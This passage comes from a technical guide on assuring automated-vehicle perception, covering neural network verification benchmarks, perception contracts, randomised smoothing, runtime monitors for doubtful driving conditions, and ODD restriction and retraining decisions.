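- If it is off, h₂ is zero, and y equals x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.76.

Both results are positive, so the property holds. But 30 undecided units can produce about a billion combinations. Modern verifiers therefore bound each unit with linear functions of the inputs and split only where those bounds fail. Linear bounds account for shared pixels better than plain intervals do.

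### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on the same problems with fixed time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The table shows the results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses branch-and-bound on a graphics processor.

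| Task | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per case | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Everyday objects, vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | – | 8,112 | 300 s on average | 72 | 66 | 0 |
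| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Object recognition (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |

(For the single object detector, the competition report lists a range of 22,000 to 37 million parameters. One network cannot have a range of sizes, so the table omits the figure.)

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier proved every case for VGG16, the largest network in the table, but some of those cases allow only a single pixel to change. It proved none of the 45 cases for the traffic-sign networks and found counterexamples in 36 of them, although those networks recognise 82% to 96% of the signs in their German test set.

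Training also affects how much can be proved about a network. The YOLO network was trained on images altered to cause errors, which makes proofs easier. Developers can train a network specifically for provability, but this makes it less accurate. One such network for small pictures of everyday objects classifies 83.5% of them correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove robustness to changes of two grey levels for 66.0%. A network with the same design, trained for changes of eight levels, classifies only 57.2% correctly, and robustness to those changes can be proved for 35.5%.

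Vehicle cameras produce much larger images than those in the YOLO benchmark. A colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels has more than 200 times as many input values. The benchmark also uses a much smaller network in place of most of the original one.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from the winner. They penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the vision transformer task, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. The task's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the competition offers little protection against false proofs in that task. Rounding errors can also change the verdict in borderline cases. A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is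 to have tools produce proofs that a separate program can check. It would be sensible to require such proofs in a safety case.

### Bounding the overlap between boxes

For an object detector, a proof needs to cover the box's position as well as its class, because the box could drift off the pedestrian while the class stays the same. The YOLO benchmark requires at least one box to still predict the same object with enough confidence, but its description sets no minimum overlap with the correct box. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) adds that condition. A standard verifier calculates a range for each edge of the predicted box, and a second step calculates the lowest IoU with the correct box that any box within those ranges can have.

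Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide, and the left and right edges of the predicted box can each be up to 6 pixels off, while its height is exact. A simple interval calculation takes the smallest possible shared width, 28 pixels, and the largest possible box, 52 pixels wide:

28 / (40 + 52 − 28) = 0.44

This is below the usual limit of 0.5, but it combines two different boxes. Cohen and colleagues showed that IoU rises whenever an edge moves toward its correct position, so the true minimum occurs when every edge is at one end of its range. Here the worst box is 28 pixels wide and lies inside the correct one, so its IoU is 28/40 = 0.70.

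The test used a small runway detector and 40 synthetic images of one airport. The table gives the share of boxes proved to keep an IoU of at least 0.5. All the results use the same verifier for the first step.

| Change to the image | Simple calculation | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 0.0004 per pixel | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise of up to 0.0008 per pixel | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness change of up to 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
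| Brightness change of up to 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one grey level is about 0.004. The noise is at most a fifth of a grey level, less than an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and the brightness change is at most two levels. A cloud passing in front of the sun changes an image far more. The proofs cover larger changes for brightness than for noise because a brightness change alters every pixel by the same amount, so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands.

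### Rotation and camera position

A pothole or a slightly loose bracket can tilt a camera by a degree. The tilt changes many pixels by large amounts, but in a pattern that geometry determines. For a flat surface, such as a traffic sign, a formula relates the two views. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) use this formula to calculate how each pixel value can change as the camera moves. They then enclose those values between straight lines and pass the lines to a verifier.

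The method was applied to networks from the competition, using 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of images for which the proof succeeded.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (the image rotates), up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down), up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right), up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
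| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |

A separate network that decides whether a runway is visible did little better. The proof succeeded for 16% of images when the camera could move by 10 cm, and for 1% when it could rotate by 1°.

The other images may not all cause errors, because 178 traffic-sign runs timed out and the straight lines also enclose combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. Still, the competition's counterexamples show that these sign networks are fragile even to simple pixel changes. The method assumes a flat object with nothing in front of it, so it suits signs and road markings better than pedestrians.

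### Perception contracts

Engineers can also prove, without analysing the network, that the vehicle stays safe as long as the perception error stays within a stated limit under named conditions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes this as a perception contract with two requirements. The contract must allow every output that the real component can produce in those conditions, and the vehicle must stay within its safe set for every output that the contract allows.

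In an invented lane-keeping example, x is the car's distance from the lane centre, and it must stay below 0.8 m. At each step, the controller corrects half of the distance it measures, and wind can push the car by up to 0.1 m. If the measurement error is at most E, the next distance is at most

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × E + 0.1

With E = 0.5 m, this is 0.75 m, so a car that starts within the limit always stays within it. With E = 0.8 m, it is 0.9 m, and the proof fails. The largest tolerable error is 0.6 m, a requirement the perception team can test.

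The limit on the error usually comes from data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes the perception software in its aircraft landing and drone racing examples as far beyond what network verifiers can handle. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) sampled simulated camera images from pairs of drones at five fog levels and fitted an error limit for each level. The limit grew much faster with distance in thicker fog, so a contract fitted in clear air would be wrong in fog.

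In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used data to learn a set that contains the true position with high probability. A quadcopter that used this set landed safely, whereas one without it did not. But the safety claim also holds only with high probability. To show that the error exceeds 0.5 m in fewer than 1% of encounters, engineers still need 299 independent encounters without a violation in each set of conditions specified in the contract. A limit on position error also does not cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses, so the contract needs a separate condition for missed detections.

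### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee for networks too large for a verifier. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives that answer with probability at least p, the majority answer cannot change within the distance

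R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and p is above one half. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network reports a pedestrian in all 1,000 copies. The 95% lower bound on p is 0.997, so R = 0.25 × 2.75 = 0.69. A single pixel can change by 0.69, but if all the pixels of a 1000 × 600 colour image change equally, each can change by only about an eighth of a grey level.

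The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of a frame rather than to the original network, so the vehicle must also compute this vote while driving. With 100 copies of each frame at 10 frames per second, the network must run 1,000 times per second. The noise can also hide a distant pedestrian who covers few pixels. Other versions of smoothing cover camera movement, but Durand and colleagues point out that these versions need a 3D point cloud of the scene.

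### No formula for a pedestrian

The main objection to proofs about perception networks is that they cover only the neighbourhoods of labelled images. Engineers have to start from labelled images because nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian at night. This problem doesn't arise for the aircraft collision avoidance networks in the competition, whose inputs are five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Engineers can write "the other aircraft is far away" as a range of those numbers and prove a property for the whole range.

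Together, those neighbourhoods do not cover the ODD. If a pedestrian in a black coat stands in front of a white wall, shifting her by one pixel changes the values along her outline by up to 255 levels. The shifted image shows practically the same scene but lies far outside a neighbourhood of one or two levels. Even ten thousand proofs around daytime images do not establish how the network will perform on an image of a child on a rainy night.

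One way around this is to describe images by the factors used to generate them. A competition task connects a network that generates pictures of a vehicle ahead to a second network that estimates the vehicle's distance. The inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so a proof covers a small range of scenes rather than a set of pixel changes. The winner proved 8 of 21 cases and refuted 12. However, the pictures measure at most 64 × 64 pixels, and the proof covers only what the generator can draw, which excludes fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

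### Failed proofs as a sign of doubtful conditions

A failed proof can also be useful. If the certified radius, the largest distance for which a proof succeeds, is small for most images taken in fog, engineers have a reason to test fog more thoroughly. They can calculate the radius without a label, so they can also search unannotated recordings.

There is some evidence for this. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) found that the average radius was much larger for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified ones, even when calculated with a fast, incomplete verifier. *RAT* (2025) found the same pattern with estimated radii, which outperformed other confidence measures on many benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues came closest to identifying an operating condition. Under a brightness change of 0.002, their runway detector was unstable when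 the aircraft was far away, and the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in one image.

The first two findings concern individual inputs, and the third comes from one small network and one airport. To show that the radius identifies weak conditions, engineers would have to check whether the cells with the smallest average radius also have the highest miss rates on new encounters. A small radius may have other causes, such as loose bounds or low contrast, since a change of two grey levels matters more in a dark image.

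A large radius is not evidence that a condition is safe. A detector that misses people on skateboards may miss them consistently, even when the pixels change, and its radius would then be large in the cases it gets wrong. Engineers can use small radii to decide where to test next, but they should not remove a condition from the test plan because its radii are large.

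## Recognising doubtful conditions while the vehicle is driving

A runtime monitor is a separate function that estimates, during the drive, whether the vehicle should rely on its perception output. Because it lacks the correct answers that engineers use in tests, it calculates a score from something it can measure, such as rainfall, the camera image or the detector's internal values. If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the vehicle switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, relying on another sensor or stopping.

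### What the vehicle does after an alarm

In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an early proposal, Shafaei, Kugele and Osman (2018) described a monitor that checks each input against the training data before the network uses it. An invalid input puts the car into a fail-safe mode, which could mean slowing, halting or handing control to the driver. They assumed that engineers had chosen the action beforehand. But the best action depends on the situation. A driver who is reading cannot take over within a second, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard.

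Slowing down is often the mildest option, and the braking formula gives the speed to slow to. If fog reduces the distance at which the camera reliably detects pedestrians to 20 m, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road after a 0.5 s delay must drive at 39 km/h or less to stop within that distance. Slowing gently from 70 km/h to that speed, at 2 m/s², takes more than 4 s. A monitor that measures thickening fog can give that much warning, but one that reacts to a single bad frame usually cannot.

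Colwell proposes a more graded response in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. The vehicle stores a description of its ODD and changes it during the drive according to what its systems can still do. For example, a car with a failed headlight could exclude unlit roads for the rest of the trip and continue on lit ones.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the ODD. Using a rain sensor, a light sensor and satellite positioning, it can raise an alarm in heavy rain, in darkness or on the wrong kind of road. With a map or a weather forecast, it can do so minutes in advance. It misses every failure in permitted conditions, and any condition that nobody listed or no sensor measures. For instance, a rain sensor on the windscreen may not detect the spray behind a lorry further ahead.

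Engineers can also learn the limits from the detector's own errors. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, group driving data around typical examples, called prototypes. One prototype is a city street in clear weather by day, with an image contrast of 0.67. New conditions o belong to the group around prototype p to the degree

μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

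where σ describes how spread out the group is. The value is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of σ. A rule for each group predicts whether the detector will make an error, and engineers can read the prototype to find out which conditions the rule covers.

Salvi and colleagues report that their monitor improved safety more than other monitors did on the driving data they evaluated, without a loss of availability (the ability to carry out the trip). However, their allowance for sampling error is too small for groups with few errors. It is proportional to √(γ(1 − γ)/n), where γ is the observed error rate and n is the number of cases, so it is zero for any group with no observed errors, even a very small one.

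### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution detector measures how unusual an input is, so nobody has to list the conditions. A common method converts the training images into embeddings and calculates their mean m and covariance Σ, which describes how the values vary together. For a new image with embedding z, the squared distance is

D² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

When each image is described by a single value, D is the number of standard deviations between that value and the training mean. If the training images average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 17 has a D of 3.5. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass and the other 5% raise an alarm.

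This kind of monitor can detect mud on the lens or a snow-covered street, but it can miss a distant skateboarder because the image as a whole still looks ordinary.

Detecting unusual inputs is different from detecting errors. Suppose a car encounters 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of them in unusual images, and its pedestrian detector misses 25 of those 500 and 75 of the other 9,500. A monitor that perfectly identifies unusual images would raise 500 alarms but catch only 25 of the 100 misses. In the other 475 alarms, the pedestrian detector would have been right.

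Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge monitors by how well they reject wrong outputs. In their experiments, comparing monitors by how well they recognised unusual inputs did not identify the one that caught errors best. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model is not accurate enough on it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data usually contain such inputs, because classifiers rarely get every training example right.

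Work on aircraft landing systems has adopted the same distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats rejecting wrong outputs and detecting unusual data as separate tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that looks for errors inside the network. It discards an output when the internal features the network normally relies on are missing, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. To apply this to a pedestrian detector, engineers would first have to find out which internal features it uses.

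### Estimating the network's uncertainty

A detector's confidence scores are called calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that boxes with a score of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. Scores are not always calibrated. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the value z that the network calculates before its final step by a constant T, which engineers choose using test data. With z = 3, the score is 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95 without scaling and 0.82 with T = 2.

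An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. Suppose five of them score one object at 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.20, and score another between 0.58 and 0.62. Both sets of scores average 0.60, but the standard deviation is 0.28 for the first object and about 0.01 for the second. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the object, while close agreement on a middling score suggests an ambiguous image, such as a blurred shape. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from one network by running it repeatedly with different randomly chosen units switched off. At 10 frames per second, 20 runs per frame require 200 runs per second.

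Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around each new estimate. For example, engineers measure the error in the estimated distance to a pedestrian in 99 encounters and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 2.1 m, the range "estimate ± 2.1 m" will contain the true distance in at least 90% of new encounters, if they come from the same mix of conditions. This guarantee is an average over all conditions, so if 5% of encounters happen in fog, the range could miss the true distance in every one of them and still contain it in 90% of encounters overall.

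These methods are useful for doubtful detections but much less useful for missed ones. Networks trained on the same images can give the same wrong answer, and a pedestrian the detector misses completely may have no box and therefore no score.

### Comparing sensors and successive frames

A second perception model can sometimes reveal a pedestrian that the first one missed. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the object lists of several different models. Comparing every object would be impractical, so the monitor calculates a safe zone around the car from its direction, speed and steering angle, and compares only the safety-critical objects inside it, by class, distance and bounding-box size. It excludes inconsistent results when the car combines the models' outputs.

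With only two models, a mismatch does not show which one is wrong, and discarding a detection made by just one of them would be dangerous if the pedestrian is real. The driverless-train design by Peleska and colleagues instead treats every disagreement as an obstacle, which causes more needless stops.

Neither rule helps when both models miss the same person. If a camera model misses 2% of pedestrians, a lidar model misses 3%, and their misses are independent, both models miss the same 0.06% of pedestrians. If fog or a parked van hides 1% of pedestrians from both sensors, the shared miss rate is at least 1%, about 17 times as high.

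A monitor can also compare successive frames. A pedestrian 15 m ahead cannot disappear within a tenth of a second, so the monitor should raise an alarm if the detection does. It should also raise one if an object keeps changing class, as happened in the Tempe crash. This check misses people whom the detector never finds.

Combining successive frames can also reduce errors. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) combined successive classifications of traffic signs by majority vote. This lowered the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% after ten images. Multiplying the error probabilities of individual images, so that two 10% chances of error become 1%, produced far too optimistic estimates in the experiment because errors on images of the same sign are not independent.

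### Uncertainty wrappers

Groß and colleagues work at Fraunhofer IESE, the German software research institute that developed the uncertainty wrapper. The wrapper treats the network as a black box and turns offline test results into an error estimate that the vehicle can look up while driving.

1. Engineers record the conditions of many test images, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens, and whether the network was right.
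2. An algorithm fits a decision tree to these records, so that each final group, called a leaf, has a fairly uniform error rate.
3. Engineers count the errors in each leaf on new images that represent normal use, and calculate an upper confidence bound.
4. During the drive, sensors measure the conditions, and the wrapper finds the matching leaf and passes its bound to the planning software.

A separate check estimates whether the vehicle has left the area or conditions for which engineers built the network, for example by comparing its position with a map.

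The invented detector, which had a 1% limit on missed pedestrians, had upper bounds on its miss rate of 0.7% in daylight, 7.2% on dry nights and 4.9% on rainy nights. A wrapper with a leaf for each of these conditions would let the car drive normally only by day. It would treat rainy nights as doubtful because the 60 test encounters were too few to show whether the detector met the limit. If engineers required at least 200 encounters per leaf, the algorithm would have to merge the two night leaves, and the upper bound for any night would be 6.3%.

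Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per leaf and calculated the bounds at 99.9% confidence. They darkened and blurred images of German traffic signs and added effects such as rain and dirt. When the wrapper also used results from earlier images of the same sign, it could give an error bound of 0.72% for 66% of cases.

That bound may be too low because the calibration images came from 392 recorded approaches to a sign, each repeated in 28 artificial settings. If each approach counts only once, even a perfect result would give a bound of 1.7%.

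A wrapper's uncertainty estimate can change abruptly at the edge of a leaf of its decision tree, for example when a pedestrian's distance increases from 14.9 m to 15.1 m. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tested five smoother alternatives on pedestrian detection in the CARLA simulator. They compared them using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored slightly better than a single tree (0.119 against 0.122). But the part of the score caused by underestimating the error rate was 0.059 for the forest and less than 0.000001 for the single tree. The single tree is therefore the safer choice, despite its sudden jumps.

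The tree accounted for about 40% of the variance in whether the detector was right, so pedestrians in the same leaf still differed much in how hard they were to detect. The models also used the pedestrian's distance, which the simulator supplied. A real car can't measure the distance to a pedestrian whom none of its sensors has detected, so it would have to use a tree without distance or assume a cautious value.

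### Combining test results with an analysis of causes

Instead of a tree, engineers can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each link. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives the example of a car that parks itself. The method starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traces its causes back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog and light. Experts estimate the initial probabilities, and simulation results can refine them. The network also includes the coverage of the training data and an uncertainty estimate from Monte Carlo dropout. During the drive, the car enters the current conditions into the network and calculates the level of confidence in the detector.

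Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in CARLA but did not report how well the confidence value predicts detection errors. They also used simulation results to learn ODD limits, but two of the published rules contradict each other. At 60 km/h in light rain, with the same light and visibility, the car is inside its ODD under one rule and outside it under the other. Engineers therefore need to check learned limits before a monitor uses them.

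In the University of Waterloo thesis *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun (2022) proposes feeding offline test results into an online Bayesian monitor. In the thesis's CARLA tests, a car with a learned perception component followed a lane 100 times in each set of conditions. The table gives the average rate at which the car broke the safety rules, which limited its position in the lane and the error in its estimated distance to the vehicle ahead.

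| | Light fog | Medium fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Sunset | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Night | 8% | 20% | 31% |

Sun uses a 5% limit, which permits only light fog at noon or sunset. A fixed limit ignores how likely a violation is, and Sun warns that it could cause more false alarms. The alternative is to keep the probabilities. If sensors at night indicate a 70% chance of medium fog and a 30% chance of heavy fog, the expected violation rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 31% ≈ 23%. The planner can slow the car more at 23% than at 8%. These violation rates come from one simulated system, so engineers would have to measure them again for a real vehicle.

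### How many alarms are false

A monitor that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, because doubtful conditions are rare. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in doubtful conditions, and a monitor flags 95% of that driving and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 hours of driving, divided into 60,000 one-minute stretches.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
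| Doubtful conditions | 570 | 30 |
| Other conditions | 2,970 | 56,430 |

Only 570 of the 3,540 alarms (16%) are correct. The car has about three false alarms per hour. A taxi that stopped for every false alarm would be of little use, and each needless stop in moving traffic risks a rear-end collision. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

A correct alarm in this calculation also means only that the conditions are doubtful. Most of the time, no pedestrian is near enough for a missed detection to matter. There are 5.2 false alarms for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents per correct alarm is more than 5.2 times the harm it causes per false alarm. Slowing slightly may meet this condition even if an emergency stop does not.

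Engineers can suppress brief false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row, but this delays the response. It also removes fewer false alarms than it would if they occurred independently in each frame, because a frame that causes a false alarm usually resembles the next one.

### Monitors compared on driving data

Monitors tested recently on recorded driving were much weaker than the one in this example. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to recognise frames in which a lidar detector had missed at least one road user. They used 6,019 test frames from the nuScenes dataset and counted road users up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. The detector had missed at least one in 15% of the frames.

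The table compares four monitors. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen frame with a miss receives a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen frame without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the frames with a miss.

| Monitor | Ranking score | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low detector confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
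| Distance to similar error-free frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained on the detector's internal values, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained on the detector's internal values, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

A monitor that used the detector's highest confidence score in each frame did worse than guessing at identifying frames with missed objects. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that these frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high score. For example, a detector can give a nearby car a high score while missing the person beside it.

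Using four frames instead of one helped a little, but not in every design. A version that used values from three layers of the detector instead of two had a false-alarm rate of about 83% either way. With its false-alarm rate of 75.9%, the best monitor would raise an alarm in about 79% of all frames, and only 18% of those alarms would be correct. If the threshold were raised so that the monitor caught half of the frames with a miss, 27% of its alarms would be correct. These results fit Yatbaz and colleagues' description of the monitor as an additional signal that takes little compute, rather than a safety mechanism that works on its own.

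A missed road user does not always endanger anyone, so scoring a monitor frame by frame may make it look worse than it would be in use. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) scores monitors on whole events. It tests them on four systems that plan a path from sensor data, and checks whether an alarm comes before the planned path leads to a collision in the recording. A monitor called RiskMonitor-G caught 34% to 54% of these collision episodes, depending on the system, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds.

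The planned paths led to a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, so these systems were far less safe than a deployable vehicle. The nuScenes test data contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour. If false alarms occur independently, engineers need about three hours of driving without a false alarm to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per hour, and about 300 hours to show that it is below one per 100 hours.

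## From a located weakness to a restriction or an update

Engineers who have located a region of doubtful performance can keep the vehicle out of it, retrain the component, change the sensors or the network, or run more tests. The best choice depends on why the performance is in doubt.

### Matching the response to the evidence

| What engineers know about the region | Response it favours |
|---|---|
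| Too few encounters for a verdict | Test more, and exclude the region until then |
| Known weak, and easy to recognise before the vehicle enters it | Restrict the ODD |
| Known weak, with few similar training examples | Collect or generate examples and retrain |
| Known weak despite many similar training examples | Change the network or the image resolution |
| Known weak, and people cannot find the missed objects in the recordings either | Add a sensor, improve the headlights or drive more slowly |

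The invented detector, which is allowed to miss at most 1% of pedestrians, missed 5% on dry nights and none of 60 on rainy nights. It needs a restriction or a repair for dry nights. To show that it meets the limit on rainy nights, it needs another 239 encounters with pedestrians without a miss. Retraining it for rain before then might repair a weakness that does not exist.

A restriction is usually the fastest response because it needs no new network. The share of encounters it removes depends on the place. Excluding all nights removes 5% in the first of the two invented cities and 40% in the second. A restriction works only if the operator or the vehicle can recognise the region in advance. A car can stay off unlit roads, for example, but it cannot avoid people in dark coats. If the weakness concerns what other road users wear or do, the restriction therefore has to cover a much wider set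 of conditions, such as all driving after dark.

Before retraining, engineers can show people the encounters in which the network missed a pedestrian, using only frames recorded while the car could still have stopped. If people can find the pedestrian, the frames contain enough information for a better network to do the same. If they can't, more training images of the same kind will probably not help, and the car needs another sensor, more light or a lower speed.

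### Daytime-only driving in an off-road study

Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation*, used simulation results to suggest an ODD restriction. Their simulated off-road vehicle followed a dirt road until it met a herd of animals and had to brake. They built eight versions of its software from two detectors, two braking rules and two speed controllers. They ran each version at four times of day in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, which gave 128 tests.

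| Time of day | Tests | Met the detection requirement | No collision | Met all four requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | 32 | 32 | 26 | 9 |
| 1 pm | 32 | 32 | 22 | 2 |
| 4 pm | 32 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Midnight | 32 | 25 | 7 | 0 |

The other two requirements concerned comfort and speed control. Samak and colleagues call the last two times "evening/night", attribute the poor results at those times mainly to perception, and suggest using the vehicle only in the morning and afternoon. Weather made little difference.

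The results support excluding the evening and night, but they do not show that the vehicle is safe by day, since 16 of the 64 daytime tests ended in a collision. They also leave the boundary unclear. Nobody tested between 1 pm and 4 pm, and the light at 4 pm depends on the season, so a limit on measured brightness would make more sense than one on the time of day.

Perception may be only part of the problem. The newer detector met the detection requirement in 63 of 64 tests and the older one in 42, yet the vehicle avoided a collision in 30 tests with the newer detector and 31 with the older. Changing the speed controller had a much larger effect. The vehicle avoided a collision in 39 tests with one controller and 22 with the other. However, a test met the detection requirement if the detector reported more than one detection during the whole run, so a detector that found the animals too late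 could still pass. At least 18 of the midnight tests met this requirement but ended in a collision. To choose between a new detector and a new controller, engineers would need to know how far away the animals were when the detector first found them.

### Retraining a cone detector in two rounds

Zhu, Tran and colleagues, in *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance*, describe a four-step cycle for repairing a network:

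1. Inspect failed test cases and suspect a weak scenario.
2. Test the network on more cases of that scenario to confirm the weakness statistically.
3. Retrain the existing network on examples of the scenario, mixed with some of the original training data.
4. Retest the scenario and all the others.

Step 3 includes the original data to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at what it learned earlier as it learns something new.

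They applied the cycle to a student racing car that drives between coloured traffic cones. Its detector, a small YOLOv5 network trained on 644 images, reached a mean average precision of 90.13% on 100 test images. Many of its errors were on images with poor light or bad weather, so the researchers used software to add seven effects to the test images, including fog, glare and water on the lens. On the resulting 700 images, the detector's mean average precision was 87.91%.

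People removed the label of any cone they could no longer recognise, for instance because thick fog hid it. This is fair for improving the network, but it excludes the cones that only another sensor could detect. The scores therefore do not measure how many cones the car would miss in fog.

For the first retraining, the researchers added the effects to a random 10% of the training images and mixed in another 10% unaltered. Mean average precision rose by about 1.6 percentage points overall, but not in every scenario:

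| Effect | Change in mean average precision (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Very bright | +6.74 |
| Fog | +1.97 |
| Rain | +1.86 |
| Lens flare | +1.39 |
| Dark | +0.63 |
| Water on the lens | −0.28 |
| Motion blur | −1.01 |

When Zhu and colleagues looked into the two losses, they found that the detector often missed orange cones, with a mean average precision of only 50.05% on them. Only 65 of the 4,738 cones in the training data were orange (1.4%), compared with 96 of the 520 in the test data (18.5%). This weakness was far larger than any weather effect they had suspected in the first round, but the good overall average had hidden it.

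They then recoloured blue cones orange in the training images and trained five new versions with different amounts of these images. The best version used recoloured images equal to 30% of the original training set and reached 65.84% on orange cones, a gain of almost 16 points. It also did better than a version trained on 145 new photographs of real orange cones. That comparison slightly favours the recoloured images, because there were more of them (about 193) and this version was the best of five.

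The gain on orange cones is so large that some of it is probably real. Its exact size is less certain, because the researchers chose the best version using the same 100 test images, plus altered copies, that had revealed the weakness. They also report no confidence intervals, so the small losses for blur and water could be due to chance. Because the same software added fog to both the training and the test images, the detector may have learned to handle simulated fog without improving in real fog.

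### An update that fixes 50 misses and adds 30

Retraining changes many parameters at once, so it can cause a regression, which is a failure in a case that the old version handled correctly. Suppose an update reduces a detector's misses from 100 to 80 in the same 10,000 recorded encounters:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects** | 9,870 | 30 |
| **Old version misses** | 50 | 50 |

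The update fixed 50 misses and added 30. A report that gives only the total misses before and after the update would show a drop of 20 but not the 30 new misses.

The improvement is probably real. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 80 encounters on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one, and the new version would do at least this well less than 2% of the time. It is better to run both versions on the same recordings, as was done here, than on separate ones. If engineers had tested them on two separate samples of 10,000, a difference of 20 misses would be much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time.

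Whether engineers should release the update depends on where the 30 new misses are. Suppose they all involve cyclists at dusk, who account for 1,000 of the encounters. The old version missed two of these cyclists, few enough to show that its miss rate was below the required 1%. The new version misses the same two and 30 others, a rate of 3.2%. The update has lowered the average miss rate from 1.0% to 0.8%, but a region that used to meet its requirement is now known to be weak.

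Engineers could release the update but not allow its use at dusk until they have repaired it, or keep the old version and its existing restrictions. They could also use the old network at dusk and the new one at other times, but then they would also have to test the switch between them.

### Fresh encounters for the retest

After retraining, a detector will usually find the pedestrians in the images engineers added to its training data, so the retest needs new encounters under the conditions that the retraining targeted, preferably with different people, streets and days.

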